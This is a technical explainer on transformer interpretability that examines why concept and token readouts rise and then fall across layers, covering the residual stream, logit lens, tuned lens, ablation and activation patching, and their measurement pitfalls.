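# Concept scores that rise and fall across transformer layers: competing circuits, the logit lens and the tuned lens

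## What can be measured at each layer of a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers. A researcher with access to a model's internals can measure, after each layer, how strongly its internal state predicts a given word or represents a concept such as honesty. Many of these measurements move steadily towards the model's final answer. Others rise through most of the layers and drop shortly before the output, which some researchers interpret as a sign that one part of the network counteracts another.

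Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a steep drop of this sort in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. They added a concept to the model's internal state and then asked the model whether it detected one. Around layer 60 the reading for "yes" came close to 100 per cent, but with the plainest prompt the most likely word at the output was still "no". (The paper places the signal in the "middle layers", meaning layers 50 to 60.) The paper calls the drop suppression, but it identifies no circuit (a set of components that carry out a task together) behind it. Whether "suppression" is the right word depends on what the reading measures and how a layer can change it.

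### The residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and maps each to a vector of 1,600 numbers, according to *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blog post that started much of the work on reading middle layers.

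Each layer computes a change to the vector and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and every token position has its own. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the state h after layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

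where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP block.

An attention head carries information between tokens. It takes a weighted mix of the streams at its own position and at earlier ones, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The many heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can study or remove one head without changing the others in that layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed vector attached, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it responds to the pattern.

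Components in different layers can affect one another only through the residual stream, whose state at any depth equals the initial vector plus every update so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. As Elhage and colleagues point out, what one component writes stays in the stream unless another component deletes it. A falling concept score therefore needs an explanation, though it may be a mundane one.

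### From the final state to a word

After the last layer, the model normalises the state, which brings its numbers to a standard scale. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

The model then multiplies the normalised state by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the state with the column for "yes" is the logit, or raw score, of "yes". Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

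Because of that division, every word's probability depends on every other word's logit. Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "yes" with a logit of 5 and "no" with a logit of 3. The probability of "yes" is then 88 per cent. If the next layer raises the logit of "yes" to 6 and that of "no" to 8, the probability of "yes" drops to 12 per cent even though its logit has risen. Whether a layer-by-layer plot shows a rise or a fall can therefore depend on which of the two is plotted. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, and researchers often follow the difference between two logits instead.

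Because the state of the stream is a sum, its dot product with the "yes" column is also a sum, with one term for each component, called that component's direct contribution to the "yes" logit. Suppose the initial vector contributes 1 to "yes", the first layer 2, the second 3 and the third −4. The running score is then 1, 3, 6, 2, and the third layer accounts for the fall. Normalisation complicates this because it divides the whole state by its size. A component that writes a large vector in an unrelated direction therefore shrinks the normalised "yes" score, even though it contributes nothing to "yes" directly. The usual remedy, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, is to treat the divisor as a constant.

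### Three kinds of readout

Researchers can apply these operations at any layer, not just the last. A readout is any number computed from one layer's state, and readouts in this field fall into three types.

A word readout, or logit lens, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the output of a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and gives a logit or probability for a token. The "yes" readings in Qwen use this method. It requires no training or labelled examples, but it can only measure what a token in the vocabulary expresses.

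A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled states. To read sentiment, researchers collect a layer's states on positive and negative sentences, fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, and check it on held-out sentences. The output is a score or a probability for the label. Probes can detect properties that no single word names, but they need labelled data and, as Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses*, a separate probe for every layer. A flexible enough probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the state, so some researchers run the same probe on randomised labels as a control.

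A concept direction is a vector that researchers use to represent a concept or trait. They most often compute it as the difference between the average states on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. The readout is the projection of a new state onto that direction, called a trait score when the concept is a personality trait.

All three measurements are based on a dot product between the state and a vector, though a probe adds a constant and sometimes a squashing function. Comparisons across layers depend on whether that vector stays the same. The unembedding column is the same at every layer, but probes usually change, so a curve of probe scores combines measurements made with different vectors. Practice varies for concept directions. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) defends using a direction fitted at one layer throughout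 the network, arguing that all components share the same stream. Using the same direction makes the comparison possible but does not guarantee that it still represents the same concept twenty layers later.

None of these readouts shows that the model uses the information it recovers. An accurate probe establishes a correlation between states and labels, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that the model's prediction depends on the property. Word readouts don't establish use either. A token that ranks first in the middle of the network may never reach the output, and Lincroft and colleagues add that information later layers rely on may not appear among the top tokens.

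A readout's trajectory is the sequence of its values from the first layer to the last. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), another study in which researchers disturb a model's internal state and test whether its answers register the change, reports that the correct answer emerges gradually between layers 4 and 20. A reversal is a trajectory that rises and then falls before the output, or falls and then rises. Even a simple prompt can produce one. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the series "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in the middle layers before the model produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". With only one prompt, the reversal could reflect the suppression of a stereotype, or merely a first guess that a better one replaced.

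### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a component does, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation removes a component's output while the rest of the model keeps running. The simplest version sets the output to zero, and another sets it to its average over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

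Activation patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by its saved value from the first run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names.

The sign of the change matters most for reversals. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) measures how the probability of a reading of an idiom changes after an intervention. A fall implies that the reading needed the component, while a rise implies that it did not and that the component may even inhibit it. Inhibition is only one possible explanation, because an ablation can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, and the output can then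 change for reasons unrelated to the component's normal function. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because backup heads sometimes take over part of its function when it is removed. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

Deleting whole layers is a poor way to study the drop in the "yes" reading in the last two or three layers of Qwen, the 64-layer model. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that losing a middle layer did little damage, while losing the first or last layer broke the model. If Qwen behaves like these smaller models, deleting its final layer would ruin its predictions in general, and we would learn little about "yes" in particular. A useful test therefore has to target individual heads or neurons.

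### What competing circuits would have to do

For competing circuits to explain a reversal, three things must hold of the same readout on the same inputs:

1. Some components raise the readout.
2. Other components lower it.
3. Removing the components that lower it makes the readout higher at the model's output.

The first two conditions are easy to meet. With a fixed vector and a fixed divisor, a score that rises and falls must contain positive and negative direct contributions, so finding a late layer with a negative contribution mostly restates the shape of the curve. The removal test is harder to pass because later components read what the removed one wrote, and they may respond to its absence in ways that cancel or reverse the expected gain in the score.

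The choice of readout also matters here. If the readout is the probability of "yes", a component that only raises "no" also lowers the readout, and removing it will tend to raise the readout again. This is competition between two answers, but it is weaker evidence of competition than a component that acts on "yes" itself. Comparing "yes" with a third word, such as "maybe", can separate the two cases, because a component that only raises "no" doesn't change "yes" relative to "maybe".

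"Suppression" can also mean either supporting or opposing the model's final answer. In the Qwen case, where the final answer is "no", a late component that lowers "yes" would oppose the signal from the earlier layers and support the final answer. A component that lowers "no" would oppose the final answer, and removing it would make the model more certain of "no". Lad and colleagues describe both possibilities for what they call suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens and are densest in the last layers. These neurons can make a prediction more confident by lowering the scores of the runners-up, or reduce overconfidence by lowering the score of the leading token. Only a component that lowers "yes" could explain why the reading for "yes" fell, so evidence that a model suppresses its own top answer does not necessarily help explain a reversal.

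A concept score may also rise and then fall for two reasons that don't involve competing circuits. Later layers may encode the same information differently, so that a readout that fitted the state at layer 40 no longer fits it at layer 60. Or the concept may be an intermediate result that the middle layers produced and later layers used, and that was no longer needed at the output.

This second explanation is hard to distinguish from real opposition. Lad and colleagues suggest that the last layers remove obsolete features that would only add noise to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of something similar in heads and neurons that read information from the stream and write back its negative. This may free space in the stream, since a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Such a component lowers the readout. If removing it also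 raised "yes" at the output, it would meet all three conditions, even if it only cleared out obsolete information and had nothing to do with "yes" as an answer, because the definition is based on effects.

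## The logit lens and its errors

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a high logit lens reading for "yes" around layer 60 of Qwen. This reading shows what the model would output if its last four layers added nothing. Models are not trained to run without those layers, so the logit lens needs checking before anyone relies on such a reading.

### Where the formula comes from

Let uₖ be everything that layer k adds to the residual stream, from its attention heads and its MLP block together. In a model with L layers, the final state is the state after layer l plus every later update, so

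output logits = Norm(hₗ + uₗ₊₁ + uₗ₊₂ + … + u_L) × U

where Norm is the final normalisation and U is the unembedding matrix. Up to this point the formula is exact. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, then derive the logit lens by setting all the later updates to zero:

logit lens at layer l = Norm(hₗ) × U

The derivation holds only for models whose layers do nothing but add to the stream. Some transformers also normalise the stream after each layer, so their final state is not a plain sum. Belrose and colleagues left OPT 350M out of their tests for this reason.

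Setting the later updates to zero is the same as deleting all the later layers at once. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues could delete any single layer except the first with almost no loss of accuracy. In separate tests, Lad and colleagues found that the last layer was also essential. But deleting twenty layers at once may still make a model inaccurate.

The logit lens treats the output of the remaining layers as zero, which is as arbitrary a choice here as it is in ablation. Suppose the last few layers lower the logit of "yes" by 3 on every text, and earlier layers compensate for this. The lens leaves out the −3 until those last layers have run, so every curve for "yes" drops near the end. Zero ablation of those layers would raise the logit, which would seem to confirm that they suppress "yes". Replacing their output with its average would keep the −3 and show no effect. Researchers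 therefore need to compare a late drop with the curves for ordinary text before attributing it to a particular prompt.

There is still some reason to expect sensible readings from the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the direction that would most quickly reduce the model's prediction error. At every layer, at least 95 per cent of the updates pointed at least slightly in that direction. The match was weak, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value (1 would be a perfect match), but it was far stronger than random vectors with the same number of dimensions would show. So the layers tend to improve the prediction step by step, though the score of any one word can still rise and fall along the way.

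### GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

nostalgebraist named the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2 using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. By the middle of the network, the lens often showed a fair guess at the next token, and later layers refined it. For example, after "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at earlier layers and "oregressive" at later ones.

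In one of the post's examples, the top reading after "model with 175" was "million" in earlier layers and a comma at the final layer. (The actual next word in the abstract is "billion".) "Million" must therefore have risen and then lost its lead, in an ordinary sentence with no obvious reason to suspect suppression.

The logit lens would fail if a network rotated its state into new coordinates at every layer. A network could do this without losing information, but the unembedding matrix would then produce gibberish until the end. The post also gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing to learn. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are tendencies that a model can depart from.

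Even on GPT-2, the lens missed some information. The post gave the model a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked high only in the very last layers. Some information about the word remained at the position of the first "plasma", and the post suggests that the model copied it from there in the late layers. Since the lens reads one position at a time, a flat curve can mean that the information is at a different token.

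In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note about a new notebook that tried the lens on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. According to Belrose and colleagues, the lens failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo, and the notebook introduced a variant that keeps the last layer:

extended lens at layer l = Norm(hₗ + F(hₗ)) × U

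Here F(hₗ) is what the last layer would add if it received the middle state directly. The 2021 note says that the variant "dramatically helps with interpreting some models". But on GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when they kept the last layer.

The extended lens can also remove a reversal from the curve. If the last layer lowers "yes" by the same amount on every text, the extended lens subtracts that amount from every reading, so the final drop disappears. This is useful if the drop was an artefact of leaving the layer out, but the extended lens could equally hide a real effect of the last layer. It also feeds that layer states it never receives in normal use, which may introduce new errors.

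Part of the trouble with GPT-Neo may come from a large constant shared by the vectors for its input tokens. In the comments under the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, one reader reported that these vectors nearly all point the same way, and another traced this to the constant. The vectors had an average length of 11.4, and the average of all the vectors had a length of 11. If the input vectors are multiplied straight back into the vocabulary, the top token is always the one with the longest vector, whatever the input. These informal measurements cover only the input vectors, but they show how a word can top the list for reasons unrelated to the text.

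### The faults measured in 2023

Belrose and colleagues measured the logit lens's faults across several families of models. Those models are now old, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the same faults could occur in any transformer.

The most obvious error is that the logit lens may give implausible readings. It gave poor predictions for much of the depth of BLOOM and OPT 125M, as it had for GPT-Neo. In such models, noise would hide a real peak in the middle layers, and it can also produce a false one. Some token has to rank first at every layer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 or more, many will rank first by chance and then fall again. A researcher who looks at the readings before choosing which word to track can find reversals almost anywhere.

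In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading was also often the input token, the word the model had just read, in more than half of the layers. This almost never happened in GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores, so an unchanged input vector would read as its own token. In a model with this design, the input token should stay on top while the state still resembles its starting point. This could easily create a false reversal. If a prompt ends in "yes" and a researcher measures "yes" at that position, the reading starts high because the word is in the input, then falls as the model computes its prediction of the next word. Meanwhile, the input token takes up most of the probability, which would hide a rise in any other word.

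The third fault is bias. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text and compared it with the average probability at the model's output. They measured the difference across the whole vocabulary using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens gave a typical token in the model's output only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of the probability the model gave it. The outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

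Bias in the lens can produce a reversal that has nothing to do with the prompt. If the lens overrates "yes" at layers 40 to 60 on all texts, "yes" will appear to rise there and drop afterwards. If it underrates "yes" at those layers, a real peak may look flat. Reading the same word at the same layers on unrelated prompts would control for this. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a forum post that compared two lenses on GPT-2, describes a related problem in which common tokens scored well on one of its measures whether or not the lens had extracted anything real. The same problem could affect "yes" and "no", since both are common tokens.

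Belrose and colleagues also found that a few of the numbers in the state can be far larger than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers appear at layer 4 and dominate the state's variation from then on. After normalisation, a value that large shrinks all the other scores, which flattens the lens's probabilities. If a later layer cancels the outlier, the other scores grow again. A word could then seem to rise or fall sharply when nothing about that word has changed. The outliers may also directly raise or lower a particular word's score for as long as they last.

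With the outliers removed, the covariance matrix of Pythia 12B's states also changed gradually across layers. This matrix records how each pair of numbers in the state varies together across many texts. The further apart two layers were, the less their matrices resembled each other, which is evidence of representational drift. The change was often sharpest at the final layer.

This fault probably causes the most trouble for interpreting reversals. The unembedding matrix was fitted to final-layer states, and if those differ abruptly from the states just before them, the lens may score the earlier ones wrongly. A concept could be present in the middle layers but score low because it lies in a direction that the matrix doesn't associate with the right word. It could also score high because an unrelated feature happens to lie along the matrix's "yes" column until the last layer moves it. In either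 case the score would be corrected only at the very end, where the drop in Qwen also occurred.

These faults can also lead to wrong conclusions about when a model reaches its answer. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer to a question stopped changing. They expected the model to settle in later layers on questions it had learned later in training. On nine of eleven tasks, the logit lens gave the expected positive correlation. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same, it gave −0.34, while a lens with a fitted correction for each layer gave 0.585. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that the model tended to settle earlier on the QQP questions it had learned later. The logit lens did give the higher correlation on three tasks.

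### Can the curve be read as a change of mind?

Belrose and colleagues argue that if the lens is biased, a reversal cannot be described as the model first believing "yes" and then deciding on "no". Their argument comes from the theory of rational belief. If you already know that tomorrow's evidence will on average make you more confident of something, you should be more confident of it today. A rational forecaster can therefore change her mind in either direction, but nobody with only her information should be able to predict which.

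Suppose the logit lens at layer 20 gives the word "the" an average probability of 1 per cent, and the final layer gives it 5 per cent. Someone who took the layer-20 reading as fair odds would sell, for 1p, a ticket that pays £1 if the next word is "the". If the final layer is right on average, the ticket is worth 5p. A buyer who knew about the bias could make an average of 4p per ticket, however many they bought, without reading the text.

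The argument applies to reversals as well as to average bias. A single rise and fall can be rational, just as a weather forecast can go from 30 per cent to 90 and back to 10 as reports come in, but a regular pattern of reversals is not. If "yes" is near 100 per cent at layer 60 on a whole class of prompts, and the model then answers "no" to most of them, the layer-60 reading is predictably wrong as a forecast, so it isn't the model's estimate of what it is about to output.

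Logit lens readings can be useful despite their bias. A network need not have rational beliefs at every layer, and a number that is a bad forecast may still track something real, such as whether the researchers have planted a concept. If the bias is about the same on two prompts, comparing them largely cancels it out, so the difference between a prompt with a planted concept and one without it is better evidence than either curve alone.

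A lens can be unbiased without being informative. Belrose and colleagues test for bias by comparing only averages over many texts. A lens that returned the model's average word frequencies at every layer, regardless of the input, would pass this test perfectly but would provide no information about any particular text.

### Mistakes in using the lens

Some false reversals come from coding errors. Software libraries often return a list of the states after each layer, in which only the last state has already been through the final normalisation. A researcher who applies that normalisation to the whole list therefore normalises the last state twice.

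Normalising twice distorts the scores because normalisation multiplies each number in the state by a learned scale, and applying that twice squares the scale. Normalisation also rescales the state as a whole, but repeating that step changes nothing. Suppose that "yes" depends on one number in the state, currently 3, and "no" on another, currently 2, with learned scales of 1 and 1.4. Ignoring the common divisor, normalising once gives scores of 3 for "yes" and 2.8 for "no", while normalising twice gives 3 and 3.92. "Yes" therefore leads at every layer until the last, where the bug alone puts "no" ahead.

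The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) made this mistake by normalising the last layer twice. The paper studies what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does when a prompt tells it not to use a certain word, for example by asking for the capital of France without "Paris". The second version lists the mistake among several errors and reruns all the experiments. It also confirms for every prompt that the lens's reading at the last layer equals the model's actual output, which is the right check.

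In the corrected curves, the probability of the forbidden word still peaks around layer 25 (the layers run from 0 to 27) and then falls when the model obeys the instruction. When the model disobeys, the probability keeps rising. The double normalisation therefore can't explain the reversal. However, the check covers only the last reading, so it doesn't establish whether the peak at layer 25 is accurate.

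In the Qwen experiment with "yes" and "no", the model's most likely word with the plainest prompt really was "no". Even without seeing the code, we know that a bug in the last reading can't have produced that result. Any error would have to be in the earlier readings.

Even correct implementations of the logit lens differ. The 2020 post used states "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation", which appears to mean that it left out the learned scale, while Belrose and colleagues apply the full normalisation. As the example above shows, the scale alone can decide which word ranks first, so two papers that both report a "logit lens" may have measured slightly different things.

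Words split into several tokens cause a different problem, because researchers usually track only the first token. In the analogy from Lincroft and colleagues' workshop, the model's answer began with "co", which could start "copilot", "coach" or "cook", so a rise and fall in the score for "co" might reflect any of these words. Rana also tracked only first tokens, but repeated the main analyses on the 1,071 of 2,500 prompts whose target was a single token, and the main results held.

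The lens also treats different spellings as unrelated tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" each have their own column in the unembedding matrix, and so do the versions with a space in front. If the middle layers favour "Yes" and the last layers favour "yes", the curve for "Yes" falls although the answer hasn't changed. Rana added up the probabilities of a word's different spellings to measure how likely Qwen was to use the word before any prohibition. But the first version of the paper counted some variants twice, so totals could exceed 1 and had to be cut back.

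Synonyms and translations are harder to handle because there is no complete list of them. If a model moves from "yes" to "yeah", or from an English word in the middle layers to a French one at the output, the curve for the first word will fall, though the sum over all acceptable answers might be flat. It helps to fix the list of words before looking at any curves, and to check what replaced the word that fell. If "no" replaced "yes", the answer has at least changed, whereas "correct" is probably the same answer in a different word.

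Small reversals on single prompts may just be rounding errors. Rana ran Qwen in a 16-bit number format, as is common, and found that the same prompt could give different probabilities depending on which other prompts the computer processed with it. The median difference was 0.003, but the largest among 250 prompts was 0.18.

### Tests on current models

The most extensive recent check on the logit lens comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026). In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, they tested whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. They split the reasoning of nine open models into steps and used the lens to read the probability of the correct answer at each step. They counted a model as committed if that probability was above 30 per cent.

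To validate the lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method in which, roughly, the researcher copies a model's state into a separate prompt and the model generates text describing what the state contains. Over 8,864 reasoning steps from three models, the two methods agreed 75.6 per cent of the time at middle layers and 74.7 per cent at the final layer. Patchscopes found the answer and the lens didn't in about 24 per cent of cases, while the reverse happened in 0.0 per cent at middle layers and 1.5 per cent at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some answers but hardly ever detects one that isn't there.

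I would be cautious about applying that conclusion to reversals.

A lens that sometimes misses an answer could produce a false reversal. If it finds the answer at layer 25 and misses it at layer 27, the curve falls. The comparison also tested the lens at fixed depths over many steps of text, whereas a reversal is a change across depths at a single position. It recorded only which side of a threshold each reading fell on, so it would not have registered a drop from 90 to 40 per cent.

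The 0.0 per cent may also be less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues report that the lens's probability for the answer stays low for most of the network and often climbs sharply near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80 per cent of the rise usually took place in the last 13 per cent of the layers. If the lens hardly ever finds an answer in the middle layers, it has few chances to find one that Patchscopes misses, and a lens that always returned "no answer" would also score 0.0 per cent.

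The disagreement at the final layer is also odd because the lens there gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so it can't be wrong about that prediction. When Patchscopes finds the answer there and the lens doesn't, the most likely explanation is that the state contains an answer the model isn't about to write yet. If so, the two methods measure different things, and how often they agree doesn't measure the accuracy of either.

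In one of the paper's own examples, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out the inequality that gives the answer to a maths problem, 16, while the lens gave that answer a probability of 0.00. At the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", the probability jumped to 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may be tracking the model's readiness to write the answer rather than whether it has worked the answer out. Likewise, a fall in the reading could mean that the model has delayed writing a word rather than rejected it.

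Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with a fitted lens in four combinations of model and task, and the two agreed on at least 99.2 per cent of the classifications. But both lenses use the same unembedding matrix, so they can miss the same things. They would also agree very often if most steps were easy to classify. Two readouts that each independently found an answer in a random 5 per cent of steps would agree about 90 per cent of the time.

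Li and colleagues also intervened on the direction in the state that corresponds to the answer token, because agreement between readouts can't show whether the model uses what they find. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a planning task, where 11 of 20 answers (55 per cent) switched between right and wrong. On hard science questions, the figure never exceeded 10 per cent. The test was rough because the researchers tried subtracting the direction at up to ten times its actual strength, which reverses it, and reported whichever strength had the most effect. Some outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer. The results suggest that the direction matters, but they don't show that the lens measures it correctly at each layer.

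Li and colleagues also found that probabilities in Gemma 3 27B were so compressed that several of their detectors never fired. They attribute this to soft-capping, which limits how large a logit can get. Gemma 3 12B, tested separately, didn't have the problem. Such compression would flatten a reversal, so a fixed threshold could miss it.

A different kind of experiment gives some idea of which layers the lens can be trusted in. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as which month comes four months after May, then tried to change the answers by shifting the models' internal states. Shifting the state at the month named in the question worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the state at the last token towards a different answer worked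 mainly in the last third.

Haim and McNamee used a single task and didn't test the logit lens. Still, if the state at the last token only starts to control the answer in the last third of the network, a lens reading for an answer word before that point may have little to do with the model's output. Both Qwen reversals come later, at around layer 60 of 64 and layer 25 of 28, so it's more plausible that they reflect something the model uses. However, Belrose and colleagues found that the way the state is encoded also changes most sharply in the last layers.

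## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

If the middle layers encode information differently from the final layer, researchers can translate a middle state into the final layer's encoding before they read it. Two newer lenses do this with one matrix per layer. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which fits the matrix so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026, which computes the matrix by measuring how small changes at that layer affect the end of the network. Either lens can remove a reversal that the logit lens shows, but they don't always remove the same ones.

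### Training the tuned lens

The logit lens treats the output of the later layers as zero. Belrose and colleagues first replace the zero with a constant bₗ, which they learn separately for each layer l:

Norm(hₗ + bₗ) × U

In the earlier example, the last few layers lower the logit of "yes" by 3 on every text. The constant would absorb that −3, and the drop at the end of every curve would disappear.

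A constant can't correct for representational drift, because drift changes which direction in the state stands for what. The tuned lens therefore also multiplies the state by a learned matrix Aₗ:

tuned lens at layer l = Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ) × U

Multiplying the state by a matrix and adding a constant is an affine map. This can rotate and stretch the state, so it can turn a feature from its direction at layer 40 to the direction the unembedding matrix uses for it. But it can't apply a rule such as "subtract this feature only if that one is present", so it can reproduce only part of what the remaining layers do.

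Training starts with Aₗ as the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, so at first the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. The researchers then run text through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and adjust Aₗ and bₗ to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's prediction for each next token and the model's final prediction. A lens that only returned average word frequencies would pass the test for bias but score badly here, because the predictions are compared token by token.

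Training the tuned lenses takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Belrose and colleagues could fit the lenses for a whole model in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that came next, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. The lens also reuses the model's unembedding matrix, which makes it much smaller than a probe that learns a new one. For the largest GPT-2, Aₗ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new matrix took longer and often gave worse predictions.

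### How much the tuned lens improves

Belrose and colleagues measured prediction quality by perplexity. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also had much less bias and produced readable predictions at layers where the logit lens gave none.

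Some of this improvement does not depend on the text the model is reading. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, examined a tuned lens for Anthropic's own models. In the first third of the network, the learned matrix was close to the identity, and without the constant the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. The better predictions at these depths therefore came from the constant, which is the same for every input. An early reading of 2 per cent for "yes" may reflect only how common "yes" is.

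Belrose and colleagues also applied lenses fitted at one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers. Predictions got only modestly worse at nearby layers. The decline was larger where the two layers' covariance matrices differed more (the rank correlation between similarity and decline was −0.78), as we would expect if representational drift causes the errors.

This transfer helps researchers check reversals. The tuned lens uses a different map at each layer, so a sharp drop in a score between layers 60 and 61 could come from the change of map. To test this, they can read both layers with the map from layer 60. If the drop remains, the state itself has changed.

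A tuned lens trained on one model can also work on fine-tuned versions of it. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA, using Vicuna's unembedding matrix. On general text, the lens's mismatch with Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. On chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Researchers could therefore use nearly the same lens before and after fine-tuning to check whether fine-tuning introduced a reversal.

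### Two causal tests

A lens might predict the output from features that merely accompany the ones the model uses. Belrose and colleagues ran two tests for this.

The first, causal basis extraction, starts by finding the direction in the state whose removal changes the lens's output most. Removing a direction means setting the state's value along it to the average over many texts. The researchers then find the next most important direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they remove each direction from the model's own state at that layer and let the remaining layers run.

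At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that had a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

The second test, stimulus-response alignment, measures whether an intervention changes the lens's predictions and the model's output in the same way. If an intervention doubles the lens's probability for "dog", the model's output should also move towards "dog". At each layer of Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most important directions and replaced the state's values along them with values from a different text. The lens and the output agreed more at later layers, and agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

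These results are averages over ordinary text and over the whole vocabulary, so they can't validate the curve for one word on one unusual type of prompt. Both tests also judge the lens by the final output. Suppose a feature supports "yes" in the middle of the network but lowers "yes" at the output. To agree with the model in the second test, the lens would have to show the feature lowering "yes" from the start.

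### A lens that predicts the ending

Suppose a feature in the middle layers adds 4 to the logit of "yes", and later layers subtract 6 whenever the feature is present. If nothing else affects "yes", the logit lens gives a score of +4 in the middle layers and −2 at the output, so the curve changes sign.

In the texts used to train the tuned lens, the feature is always followed by a final logit of −2. The best prediction from the feature is therefore −2, and the trained lens gives that reading in the middle layers too. The reversal no longer appears in the readings, although the later layers still subtract 6. Someone who saw only the tuned lens would conclude that the model's internal state had counted against "yes" all along.

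Now suppose that the later layers subtract 6 on only one in a thousand of the texts that contain the feature. The average final logit is then 4 − 0.006, or 3.994. The tuned lens reads almost +4 in the middle on all of these texts, and on the rare ones the curve still falls to −2. If the subtraction happened on half the texts, the lens would read about +1, and the fall would look smaller than it was. (These figures assume that nothing else in the state identifies the texts on which the subtraction will happen. If something does, the lens could learn to use it, but rare texts have little influence on training.)

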